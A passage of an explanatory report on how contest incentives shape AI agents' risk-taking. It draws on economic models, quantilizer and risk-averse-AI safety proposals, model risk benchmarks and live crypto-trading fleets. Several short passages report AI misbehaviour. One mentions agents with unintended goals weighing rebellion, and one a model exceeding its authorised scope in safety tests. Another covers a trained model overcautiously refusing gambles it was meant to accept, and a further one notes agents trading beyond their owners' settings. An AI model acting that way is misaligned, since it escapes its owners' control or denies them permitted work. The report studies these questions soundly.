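If all nine rivals use B, a firm with A wins only about 2% of the time. Being the rare cautious contestant helped when risk-takers usually failed outright, but here at least one of the nine B agents scores above 100 in 99% of contests.

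### Keeping the best of several runs

A firm can often run an agent several times on the same task and submit the best result, which is called best-of-n. The expected best of *n* independent runs is

μ + σ × *e*ₙ,

where *e*ₙ is the expected best of *n* draws from a standard bell curve, about 0.56 for two draws and 1.54 for ten. The spread of an agent's results therefore counts for more as the number of runs grows.

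| Runs by each agent | A's best, on average | B's best, on average | Chance that B's best beats A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 40% |
| 2 | 106 | 113 | 57% |
| 10 | 115 | 152 | about 95% |

Two runs are enough to make B the better choice. If the firm had to add up the results of all ten runs, A would beat B 78% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the firm can tell which run was best. If its ratings have a correlation of *r* with the true scores, the expected gain shrinks to *r* × σ × *e*ₙ. For B to stay ahead of A, *r* must be above about 0.59 with two runs but only about 0.22 with ten, so a firm that judges fairly poorly will still do better with the erratic agent if it has ten runs to choose from.

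The firm must also be able to throw the bad runs away. It can easily discard a draft or unused code, but it can't discard a run in which the agent has already sent emails, placed trades or deleted files. Suppose a run that scores below 20 does lasting damage. A almost never scores that low, while B does 4% of the time. Over ten runs, B has about a one-in-three chance of causing damage at least once, however good its best run is.

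### When to stop looking

Extra runs cost money, so the firm needs a rule for stopping. Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, model a contest in which each player pays a cost *c* for every draw from a distribution of scores, and the player who accepts the highest score wins a prize *W*. Players can't see one another's draws. With no limit on the number of draws, the only equilibrium in which everybody behaves alike is a satisficing rule. Each of the *N* players takes the first score above a cutoff λ, where

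1 − F(λ) = *Nc* / *W*

and F(λ) is the chance that a draw falls below λ.

With ten firms, a $100 prize and a cost of $1 per run, each firm accepts any result in the top 10%. That is a score above about 113 if everyone uses agent A, or above about 141 if everyone uses B. Either way, a firm needs ten runs on average. Together the firms spend $100, the value of the prize, so each makes no profit on average.

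Agents can therefore still satisfice in a winner-take-all contest, but the target they accept depends on the competition. Ozdenoren and Erkurt found that, with unlimited draws, more rivals lower the target. With twenty firms instead of ten, each accepts anything in the top 20%, because a smaller chance of the prize justifies fewer draws. When the number of draws is limited, players keep some profit. If draws also cost little, adding rivals raises the target at first, then lowers it once the field is large.

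In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model, only the average prize and the prize for coming last affect how long players search, so the split of prize money among the higher places makes no difference. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, steeper prizes led students to spread their scores more widely. Ozdenoren and Erkurt's players can't change the distribution they draw from and choose only when to stop.

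A firm may also be able to choose its agent. Suppose nine firms use A and accept scores above 113, while the tenth uses B and waits for a score above 140. The tenth firm needs about 9.5 runs on average, spends 9.50 dollars and wins almost every time, so it earns about 90 dollars. Once all ten firms use B, they again earn nothing on average, but the client gains because the winning score rises from about 125 to about 190. As with best-of-n, these results depend on rejected runs doing no harm.

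### Quantilizers

Researchers in AI safety have proposed agents that deliberately settle for less than the best option they can find. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. An agent that maximises its earnings has no reason to avoid a crash unless its goal includes avoiding one.

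A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as those a competent human trader might take. It ranks those actions by how well it expects them to achieve the goal. It then picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, for example the top 10%.

A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of trusted actions makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. A disaster that a trusted trader would cause once in 10,000 decisions therefore happens at most once in 1,000. More generally, if the trusted actions cause harm worth *C* on average, and harm is never negative, a quantilizer that picks from the top fraction *q* causes at most *C*/*q* on average. An agent that samples ten trusted plans and carries out only the best one has the same limit as the 10% quantilizer, because no plan becomes more than ten times as likely. But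 it must judge the plans before acting on any of them, whereas a firm that runs an agent ten times in the real world has already acted ten times.

The limit on harm also limits success. The essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a language model that imitates a good human as the trusted distribution. If it samples one action, it is very unlikely to take over the world, and equally unlikely to solve quantum chemistry, because a random good person would do neither. Sampling more actions and returning the best output makes the model more capable but less safe.

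A winner-take-all contest gives each firm a reason to lower its quantilizer's *q*. Suppose ten firms use the same trusted distribution, rank actions perfectly, and each sample from the top 10%. Each wins 10% of the time. If one firm halves its *q* to 5%, it wins about 20% of the time. If it samples from the top 1%, it wins 65% of the time, but the upper limit on the harm it could cause rises tenfold. A firm that always takes the best action available wins every time and has no such limit. If the others do the same, all ten have equal chances again, but more harm is possible. Quantilizers were meant for an agent working on its owner's goal, and an owner whose goal is to beat other owners might not keep using one.

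Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends a different restraint, which is to train AI agents to value each extra dollar or unit of computing power less than the one before. Such an agent would rather have 40 dollars for certain than an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. If it had goals its developers never intended, it should prefer a modest but dependable payment to a risky rebellion. In reply to a reader who raised quantilizers, Forethought called them similar in spirit but said that how to train one is an open problem.

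### Choosing an agent with different aims

An owner can sometimes do better by appointing an agent whose goals differ from the owner's, which economists call strategic delegation. John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, showed this for firms that hire managers.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, each unit costs 40 dollars to make, and the price is 130 dollars minus the total number of units sold. If both owners maximise profit, each sells 30 units at 70 dollars and earns 900 dollars. Then suppose one owner hires a manager and pays a bonus for sales, so that the manager behaves as if a unit cost only 17.50 dollars. The rival sees this, expects the manager to sell more, and cuts its own output to 22.5 units. The manager sells 45 units at 62.50 dollars, and the owner earns about 1,010 dollars before paying the manager. An owner who ran the firm personally couldn't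 credibly threaten to sell so much, because selling a little less would be more profitable.

The gain comes entirely from the rival's reaction. If the rival can't see the contract, it keeps selling 30 units, the manager sells about 41 and the owner earns only about 770 dollars. If both owners hire such managers and both contracts are visible, each manager sells 37.5 units at 55 dollars and each owner earns about 560 dollars, less than if neither had. Fershtman and Judd also found that when firms compete by setting prices, the owner gains from a manager who is less eager to sell, because this encourages the rival to keep its price up.

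The same logic could apply to aggressive AI agents. Suppose two firms want one contract. If both use cautious agents, each earns 50 on average. If only one uses an aggressive agent, that firm earns 90 and the other earns 10. If both do, they damage each other and each loses 20. If one firm visibly installs an aggressive agent that it can't easily replace, its rival does better with a cautious one. If the rival can't see the choice, it may also install an aggressive agent, and both lose 20.

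A firm's announcement that its agent will never back down isn't very convincing, because rivals normally can't read the agent's instructions and the firm can change them in seconds. A rival may find out which model the firm uses and test that model itself, but Pham and colleagues found that one sentence about an executive's taste for risk could turn a mostly safe player into a mostly unsafe one.

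Owners can also use pay to change how an agent treats their money. Forethought compares this to hedge funds, where traders dislike risk to their own wealth but have bonuses that push them towards risk-neutral trades. Take an agent with the attitude to risk in *Risk-Averse AIs*' main example, for which the value of holding *w* dollars is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*).

If the agent could keep the money itself, it would trade an even chance of a million dollars or nothing for about 69 dollars. Suppose instead that the million goes to the owner and the agent receives one cent for every 1,000 dollars of profit. The gamble then pays the agent either 0 or 10 dollars with equal chance, which it values at 4.88 dollars. It will want the owner to take the gamble rather than any sure sum below about 490,000 dollars, so it is nearly risk-neutral with the owner's money.

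A deployer in a winner-take-all contest could go further and pay a fixed bonus only for coming first. With only two possible payments, an agent does best by maximising its chance of the bonus, however risk-averse it is, so against a rival at 120 it picks agent B's methods over agent A's. Training agents to be risk-averse might therefore make rebellion less attractive to them without stopping their owners from using them to gamble. This assumes that the agent cares about its pay. Deployers of today's models mostly rely on instructions and training instead.

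### The attitudes that models start with

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or none. They varied the sure amount to find where each model switched from the gamble to the sure amount. With whole numbers of tokens, an agent that maximises its expected score switches at about 9.5. OpenAI's full-size models moved closer to this over successive generations, from 7.6 for GPT-4.1 to 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6.

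The researchers think newer models simply calculate the expected value. Older models also came closer to risk neutrality when the format made the calculation easier, for instance when they could reason before answering. If this explanation is right, a recent model without instructions about the contest would pick agent A over agent B even when B has the better chance of winning. A deployer that wants to win would have to tell the model what winning requires.

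Some models' switching points also depended on whom they were choosing for. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.1 tokens when choosing for itself and at 8.0 when choosing for a person. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 switched at 9.6 and 7.8. Opus 5 was also less consistent than the other frontier models tested for stability, although one passage of the paper calls it more stable. Its switching point had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with less than 0.04 for GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6.

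Caution also grew with the stakes. When the gamble was over dollars, Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of the average value to avoid risk at 10 dollars and about 24% at 10 million. GPT-5.6 went from roughly zero to 8%. An agent tested with small sums may be more cautious with large ones.

In one set of scenarios tested by Mikaelson and colleagues, models behaved like satisficers. They turned cautious when a poor result triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. They stayed cautious however the researchers reworded the prompt, apparently because they treated the threshold as a line not to cross. In other scenarios where the models were cautious but the prompt stated no consequence, small changes of wording affected their choices much more. A prize for first place is also a threshold, but one above the likely result. A model that treated it as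 a line to reach would gamble, though the researchers did not test this. All the choices in the study were hypothetical, and the researchers warn that answers to lotteries may not predict what an agent does in real work.

### Changing a model's attitude to risk

Instructions are the easiest way to change a model's attitude to risk. Wang, Li and Chen gave six small open models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025). With a neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored about 23, which counts as average. An aggressive prompt raised its score to 45, and a cautious one lowered it to 16.

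Older commercial models had to be told to take risks. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025), GPT-4o and two versions of Claude played sellers who set a minimum price in each of 60 auctions. A high minimum can bring in more money, but it risks losing the sale. The models' prices had standard deviations of 8 to 12, compared with 23 for people. Telling a model to seek risk raised its prices, but telling it to avoid risk barely changed them, which suggests that it was already cautious. In a second task, ordering newspapers before knowing the demand, both instructions had the intended effect.

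A prompt can make a model bolder or more cautious, but it is a poor way to set an exact level of risk-taking. Wang and colleagues showed models up to 40 examples of choices made by an imaginary client with a given attitude to risk, and the models did not get better at predicting the client's next choice. Training on such choices worked much better, and with the more effective of two training methods, the models matched the client on about 85% to 98% of new two-option lotteries. They learned a strongly risk-seeking attitude as well as any other, with 94% to 98% agreement, although such choices are also easier to predict. The training mostly changed their answers about financial risks, and affected those about health, ethics or social life less.

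Other researchers have trained models to be cautious, but it is hard to make that caution carry over to much larger stakes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes training Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to 100 dollars and testing it on astronomically large ones. The best methods raised the share of safe choices at those stakes from about 2% to 70%, so the model still often made a riskier choice than the researchers wanted.

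In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described the character they wanted instead of showing the model worked examples of choices. They wrote a short "constitution" of statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", with a formula for how risk-averse the agent should be. They put it in the prompt of one copy of a model and trained a second copy to answer the same way without the prompt. Both Gemma models came close to matching their prompted copies, while the two Qwen models improved much less. Statements about identity worked better than rules about what to do in a given situation. The trained version of the largest Gemma model became too cautious and refused gambles that the constitution favoured. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, an unintended effect.

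A third approach, activation steering, changes the model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers find a direction in that activity associated with risk and push the model along it. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) reports that steering shifted a model's choices from a stock fund towards government bonds more smoothly than prompting did. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports that steering failed in a Gemma model. Pushing the model either way along the direction slightly raised its average bet and did not change its typical bet.

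One reason for such failures may be that a model's description of itself and its behaviour depend on different internal directions. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four small open models and measured how they described themselves in personality and risk questionnaires and how far they went in two games. In the games, the models turned over cards or pumped up a balloon for a growing reward until they stopped or lost it.

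Directions built from descriptions of a risk-taking person changed a model's questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but did not change its play in any of 40. Directions built from a model's own choices in a game changed its play in all 16 tests and had little effect on the questionnaires. However, these directions kept only 7% of their effect in the other game. Combining two directions could make a model describe itself as careful while it played more boldly.

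Asking a model how much risk it takes is therefore a poor way for a deployer to choose an agent. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) instead estimates a model's attitude from its decisions at different levels of perceived risk, separating how strongly it reacts to rising risk from how cautious or bold it is overall. Even a measure based on decisions may not carry over to other tasks, so a deployer would learn most by testing the agent on the kind of work it will do in the contest.

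## Which agents do deployers choose, and how do those agents fare?

In 2026, thousands of people set up AI agents to trade cryptocurrency for them, and DX Research Group (DXRG), which built the platforms, published two papers on the results. These papers are the closest evidence so far on how deployers configure agents when results are measured in money. Neither paper describes a prize for the owner whose agent did best, so they show what deployers choose when they only want a profit.

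### Five sliders

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-day event in which 3,505 users each put real money into an account called a vault. An agent ran each vault and traded 12 newly launched joke currencies, known as memecoins. The coins, not the agents, were the contestants in what DXRG called a tournament. The platform periodically eliminated the least valuable coin and used the money behind it to buy the leading one.

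Owners could pause the agent or withdraw money it hadn't spent, but they couldn't choose its trades. They set five sliders from 1 to 5 that controlled how often the agent traded, how risky its coins were, how much it spent on each trade, how long it held each coin and how widely it spread its money. They could also write instructions in their own words. All the agents ran on the same Qwen model, so most of the differences between them came from the owners' settings and from what each vault already held.

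Each agent made a decision roughly every five minutes. The share of decisions that led to a trade rose from 2.8% at the lowest setting of the activity slider to 16.8% at the highest, or from about 8 trades a day to about 48. Each trade carried a 2.3% fee. The trade-size slider raised the typical purchase from about 2% of the available money to about 95%.

The second paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), covers a later platform on which users created between 500 and 599 agents from June to August 2026. These agents traded perpetual futures, which are bets on a price with no expiry date. Most had "paper" accounts that traded an imaginary 10,000 dollars at live prices, and only a few used real money.

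Perpetual futures allow leverage, which means taking a position larger than the money behind it. At the median leverage of 5, a stake of $1,000 controls a $5,000 position, and a 20% fall in the price would wipe out the stake. The exchange closes the position shortly before that happens, which is called liquidation.

Each step up the risk-tolerance slider raised an agent's leverage by 0.425 on average, or 1.7 from 1 to 5. If an agent set to 3 used a leverage of 5, one set to 1 would use about 4.2 and lose its stake after a 24% fall in price, and one set to 5 would use about 5.9 and lose it after a 17% fall. The effect is statistically very clear but fairly modest. Owners who named a level of leverage in their written instructions also tended to get it.

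### One setting, most of the liquidations

Of 6,400 positions that agents opened and closed between June and late July, 205 (3.2%) ended in liquidation, and these accounted for 74% of gross losses. Agents that followed a momentum strategy (buying what had recently risen) with the trading-frequency slider at 5 held about 11% of all positions but had 128 of the liquidations, or 62%.

About 18% of the positions in that group therefore ended in liquidation, compared with about 1.4% of the rest. Momentum agents with the slider at 4 or below had no liquidations in 411 positions. The combination of strategy and trading frequency seems to have been more dangerous than the risk slider. This is a correlation, and owners who asked for the fastest momentum trading may have made other bold choices too. The gap remained, however, when the researchers compared positions opened on the same day.

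Agents also failed to adjust their leverage to the market. Median leverage was 5 in both the calmest and the most volatile sixth of positions, although prices varied 5.7 times as much from hour to hour in the most volatile sixth. If hourly price changes are independent, a 20% move within a day is about 13 standard deviations for the calmest group and just over 2 for the most volatile. The liquidation rate was 0.7% in the calmest group and 4.3% in the most volatile. An owner who chose a fixed level of leverage therefore took on risk that changed with the market, probably without noticing.

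Telling an agent to think about the danger did not solve this. In 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, agents stated how far the price would have to move to liquidate them. Those positions were liquidated 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. Barton and colleagues think stating the distance is a sign that the agent is already intent on an aggressive trade.

The researchers estimate that automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position, with about 60% of the improvement coming from avoided liquidations. But none of the 16 exit rules they tried made the agents profitable.

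### How owners set the sliders

Neither paper reports how many owners chose each setting, so the evidence on whether they preferred aggressive agents is indirect. The group with most of the liquidations contained 70 agents, or between 12% and 14% of all those created. Agents at the highest frequency opened about 63% of momentum positions, but because they trade more, each opens more positions, so the share of momentum owners who chose that setting is presumably lower.

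Agents on the second platform took more risk than human traders on the same exchange. Their median position was more than four times as large relative to account size. About 78% of their positions were bets on rising prices, compared with 60% for the humans. This could reflect the owners' choices, the model's tendencies or DXRG's prompts.

Paper accounts are also a poor guide to what owners want. An owner with an imaginary $10,000 loses nothing when the agent is liquidated, but may learn something or enjoy it when the agent does well. This convex reward encourages risky settings that the same person might not choose with their own savings.

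The first platform used real money, but its paper links results only to how owners instructed their agents, not to their other choices. Owners who specified when to sell or which setting to change were 4.2 times as likely to end in profit as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Of the 87 owners who set up their agents without ever using the chat, 41% made a profit. This group was small and self-selected and may have known more about trading, and the researchers warn that the comparison isn't randomised.

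An owner's settings also don't always determine what an agent does. The sliders on the first platform limited the effect of written instructions, but on the second, written instructions often overrode the frequency slider, and agents traded far more than their owners had set. An owner who chose a calm setting and then wrote an excited strategy could end up with an aggressive agent.

Vault owners deploy the agents, but DXRG, the company running the platform, had set much of the agents' boldness before any owner adjusted a slider. During testing, DXRG treated slowness to invest as a fault. In one test group, changes to the prompt, including a clearer account of how the elimination rule paid out, raised the share of money invested from 43% to 78%.

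### Most agents lost money

On the first platform, 16.2% of vaults finished in profit, and the median vault returned just under half of what its owner had deposited. Yet owners as a group withdrew 92% of the money they had deposited. This gap could arise if a few vaults did very well, if larger vaults did better than smaller ones, or if many owners withdrew money that their agents had never traded. The paper doesn't identify the cause, so the gap isn't proof of a lottery-like payoff.

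On the second platform, 15% of the 117 agents active in the week to 15 August were in profit, compared with 53% of 4,828 accounts held by ordinary traders. The fleet had lost about 217,000 dollars by late July, and would still have lost 148,000 without trading fees. The comparison covers only one week, and agents that mostly bet on rising prices would have done badly if prices fell that week. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may leave out some of the worst traders.

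Paper trading also overstates how well the agents would do with real money. Their trades never moved the price, they paid none of the regular charges that holders of perpetual futures pay one another, and the simulated exchange liquidated their positions roughly twice as late as the real one would have.

In both fleets, aggressive settings went with large losses, but this doesn't show that cautious agents earned a profit. Barton and colleagues found no strategy, prompt or group of agents that was reliably profitable. Choosing a different model didn't seem to help either. When they replayed 416 trading situations with three models, the models' decisions were statistically indistinguishable in quality. When they repeated situations in which the model had to trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice 35% of the time and the two Qwen models 90% to 95% of the time, but the changed choices were no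 worse on average. The replay cost about $204 with Claude and $8 with the cheaper Qwen model, which is one reason most of the fleet ran on Qwen.

Because the agents used the same model, they also often made similar trades, even when they were configured differently. On the third day of the first event, 1,544 of 3,454 active vaults bought the same coin within an hour, although the agents couldn't communicate. Their portfolios became more alike as the event went on. This similarity would make it hard for any owner to stand out.

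DXRG concludes that the controls around a model matter more than the model, and it has an interest in that conclusion because it built the controls. Outsiders also can't check most of the data from the second platform. But DXRG reports that its customers lost money, and it lists three earlier findings that it had to withdraw. Its comparisons of settings therefore deserve more trust than a company's claims of success would, though other researchers haven't yet repeated them.

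### Alpha Arena

Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1, is a public trading contest between AI models. In its first season, in October and November 2025, six models each received $10,000 in real money and the same prompt, and traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, their only goal was to maximise profit. They weren't told to beat each other, although spectators ranked them.

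Four of the six models in the crypto trading contest finished with a loss, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*. Qwen3 Max gained $2,232 and DeepSeek $489, while Claude Sonnet lost $3,081, Grok $4,531, Gemini $5,671 and GPT-5 $6,267. The average account lost about 28%.

Nof1 observed that Qwen, the winner, consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's or Gemini's, and reported the highest confidence in its trades. This fits the theory that a bold contestant is more likely to come first in a field of six. But boldness can also mean trading often, and Gemini, which traded the most (238 times, compared with 38 for Claude), came second to last. A week before the end, Qwen and DeepSeek had about doubled their money, but Qwen then lost nearly 40% of its account.

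The organiser, Nof1, had also pushed the models towards larger bets. In early tests, the models made so many small trades that fees consumed their gains, so Nof1 allowed leverage and encouraged fewer but larger positions. Here again, the organiser raised the stakes for a reason unrelated to rank.

### Monk mode and the race for first place

Season 1.5, in November and December 2025, moved to American shares and came closer to an experiment on tournament incentives. Eight models each traded 10,000 dollars in each of four modes at the same time, 320,000 dollars in total. In the "new baseline" mode, models had an improved prompt and access to news. In "monk mode", they were urged to protect their capital and trade less. In "situational awareness", each model saw its rank and was told to aim for first place. In the fourth mode, models had to use leverage of 20 times for a fund tracking the Nasdaq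 index and 10 times for individual shares.

The detailed results available come from a school science-fair paper and a podcast, and neither replaces a full account from the organiser. Lu's *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments* compares the first two modes for seven of the models. The figures run to 12 December, nine days after the season officially ended.

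| Model | Profit or loss, new baseline | Profit or loss, monk mode |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +$48 | +$366 |
| GPT-5.1 | −$1,959 | −$1,252 |
| Qwen3 Max | −$4,137 | −$679 |
| DeepSeek | −$5,053 | +$730 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$5,425 | −$1,915 |
| Kimi K2 | −$5,765 | −$1,045 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −$6,494 | −$1,094 |

All seven models did better in monk mode. In this case caution cut the average loss from about $4,100 to about $700 and also improved the best result. Lower fees explain only about a sixth of the difference. Average leverage hardly changed for most models, so the improvement may have come from which trades they avoided.

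The seven results weren't independent, because the models traded the same shares over the same weeks. A single bad period for the kind of trade that monk mode discouraged could have produced the whole pattern. Seven out of seven is therefore weaker evidence that the mode mattered than it would be with independent results, when it would happen by chance once in 128 tries.

Lu left out the other two modes, including the one most relevant here, in which models could see their rivals' ranks. The hosts of the podcast Limitless reported that Grok 4.20 came first in all four modes and did best in that one, finishing with $16,656. One host suggested that awareness of competitors had given the models an advantage.

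One winner's result can't show that the race for first place widened the spread of results, because a wider spread would also have made the worst accounts do worse. Testing this would require the final balances of all eight models in both that mode and the baseline, with several runs of each. The mode also changed two things at once, the information about rank and the instruction to come first.

### How much one run can prove

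Luck alone can produce impressive winners. The six returns in season 1 had a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. If eight agents have no skill and their returns follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30 points, the best of them will gain about 43% on average. Season 1.5 had 32 accounts. With that many independent accounts, the best will gain about 62% on average, not far below Grok's 67%. Grok's four wins are less likely to be luck, but the four modes ran in the same market at the same time, so one good guess about a few shares could have won all of them.

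DXRG measured the same problem directly by running identical agents whose schedules differed by 15 minutes. In one pair, the first agent lost $88 while the second gained $21. Groups of agents with the same prompt differed by about $3,500 in total. A gap between a cautious and an aggressive agent means little unless it is larger than differences of this kind. Nof1 similarly warned that a single season of its own contest can't identify the best model and that rankings varied between its test runs.

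In *FM-Bench* (2026), 15 agents competed as managers in a shared simulated league for 20 seasons. Ten different models won the title at least once, and the reigning champion retained it only 2 times out of 19. The model that came first overall won four titles, so someone who picked the winner of a random season would have had a one-in-five chance of choosing that model.

The label "aggressive" can mislead too. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), which tests how well models design trading strategies, describes Gemini 3 Pro as aggressive because it puts strong convictions ahead of protecting capital. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest annual return of the models tested, 20.8%, and the highest Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk. In Lu's figures for live trading, it lost the most.

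Giving agents more information about risk doesn't reliably help either. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) found that accurate risk reports improved the returns of some models but not others, and that some did better over short periods with a placebo report or no report.

### Agents in ordinary businesses

Most deployers choose agents that look much more cautious than those in trading contests. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and studied 20 deployments in depth. About 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Reliability was the most common difficulty.

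These answers describe what firms do but don't show that firms prefer caution for its own sake. A firm might limit its agent to ten steps because it dislikes variance, or because the agent usually fails after ten steps. In the second case, the limit would rise as models improved, even if the firm's attitude to risk stayed the same. The survey also can't show whether the tightly limited agents earned more than looser ones would have, and most of these firms weren't competing for a single prize with each task.

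Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the agent and step in rather than approve its actions in advance. The agent's longest runs before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

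As users gain experience, they give agents more autonomy. Users who had a bad start may have stopped using the tool, which would make the remaining users look more trusting. More autonomy makes large mistakes possible, but it isn't the same as more risk-taking, since an agent can work alone for an hour and do nothing unusual.

Experiments show more directly which goals people choose. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the number they reported after rolling a die, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves. When they could hand the reporting to a machine and set its goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, only 12% to 16% chose full honesty.

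The scale let participants ask for more money without telling the machine to lie. Similarly, a deployer who tells an agent to win, or turns up a slider, doesn't mention the losses that might follow. But cheating in the experiment couldn't fail or lose the participants money, whereas an aggressive agent can lose its owner's money. The participants also had no rivals, so the study shows how people set a goal when more is simply better, not whether a prize for first place would push them further.

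## What decides whether the cautious agent is the better choice?

### Pay by rank or by result

A leaderboard and a service contract can favour different agents even when the agents succeed equally often. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking, issuing a refund or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted each task 20 times, talking to a simulated customer and changing records in a database. A run succeeded only if the agent made every required change and no others. The table shows five of the models.

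| Model | Runs that succeeded | Tasks completed at least once in 20 | Tasks completed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 | 38 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average. If a contest counted only each model's best attempt, Kimi would come first of the 18 models and Astra eleventh. If a contract paid a fixed fee for each completed task, they would earn about the same. A client that needed the work done properly every time could rely on Astra for more than three times as many tasks as Kimi.

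Failure costs make the difference larger. Suppose a firm earns $10 for each task its agent completes and pays $40 for each one it gets wrong. It needs a success rate above 80% to profit, and with either model it would lose about $11 per task if it accepted all the work. It does better to accept only the tasks its agent reliably completes, which leaves at least 231 tasks with Astra and 68 with Kimi. Even these carry some risk, because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 times in a row.

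A firm that could discard failed attempts, as it can with drafts, would prefer Kimi to Astra. Astra never completed 147 of the tasks, compared with 31 for Kimi. Li and colleagues reset the database before each attempt, but a hotel or an insurer can't do that with its live records. Their simulated customers also always cooperated, so all the figures might be lower with real customers.

A client can change which agent is better by changing what it pays for. If it pays for every acceptable answer instead of only the best one, the firm no longer gains from a gamble that usually produces a useless answer. People paid by rank also tend to continue with bad projects for too long. In *Gambling in Risk-Taking Contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2021), subjects decided when to stop a project that lost value on average. A person paid by results would stop at once, but the subjects took too much risk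 in every version of the experiment. However, to pay by results, the client must put a value on each answer, and clients often choose contests to avoid doing that.

### Who bears the losses

A firm can cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets can replace its cautious agent with an aggressive one that earns an extra $50,000 a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing customers $20 million of damage. The damage averages $200,000 a year, four times the gain. But the firm can't lose more than its $1 million, so the risk costs it only $10,000 a year on average, and it gains $40,000 by switching. A firm with $50 million would have to pay for all the damage, so it would keep the cautious agent.

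Lawyers call the smaller firm "judgment-proof", because a court can't make it pay money it doesn't have. The problem, which Steven Shavell analysed in 1986, resembles Jensen and Meckling's example of an owner who gambles with lenders' money, except that lenders can charge more interest or refuse the loan, while a customer whose records an agent has corrupted never had that choice.

Errors of this kind are fairly common. Li and colleagues sorted failed runs by their main cause. In 1.9% of Astra's failures and 8.2% of Kimi's, the main cause was a change to a record that went through but was wrong. That is about 8 and 35 of every 1,000 runs, compared with more than 220 for the older o3-pro. Many failed runs also ended normally after the agent had changed records, so the firm may not notice the error until the customer complains.

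Compulsory insurance could give the small firm the same incentive as the large one. If the law required $20 million of cover and the insurer charged $200,000 a year for the aggressive agent and very little for the cautious one, switching to the aggressive agent would cost the firm $150,000 a year. The firm wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily, because $190,000 of the premium would pay for damage beyond what the firm itself could lose.

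Insurance leads the firm to choose the cautious agent only if the insurer can tell the agents apart. If it charges the same premium for both, the firm chooses the aggressive one and keeps the extra $50,000. Claims records would help little, since a 1% annual risk produces about one incident for every 100 firms each year, and firms may change their models or prompts before the insurer has learned much. The insurer could instead test the agents itself or require limits on what they can do without approval. Either approach makes insurance more expensive, and some small firms would give up agents that would have been safe.

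Developers have more reason than most deployers to care about rare failures. Suppose a model causes a serious incident once in 100,000 tasks. A deployer that runs 100 tasks a day would see one incident in nearly three years on average, while a developer whose model handles 10 million tasks a day would see about 100 every day. In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. OpenAI thus gave up or postponed sales because of the model's worst behaviour, but we can't infer from this whether a deployer in a contest would have turned the model down.

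### Repeated contests and ruin

If an agent has a 5% chance of ruining its owner in each round, the owner has about a 60% chance of avoiding ruin for ten rounds (0.95 to the tenth power) and a 36% chance of avoiding it for twenty.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how many rounds there are. Suppose a cautious agent earns 10 in every round, while an aggressive one earns 15 in each round that its owner survives and nothing after ruin. If *a* is the aggressive agent's earnings per round and *r* the chance of ruin, its average total over *n* rounds is

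*a*(1 − *r*)[1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ] / *r*.

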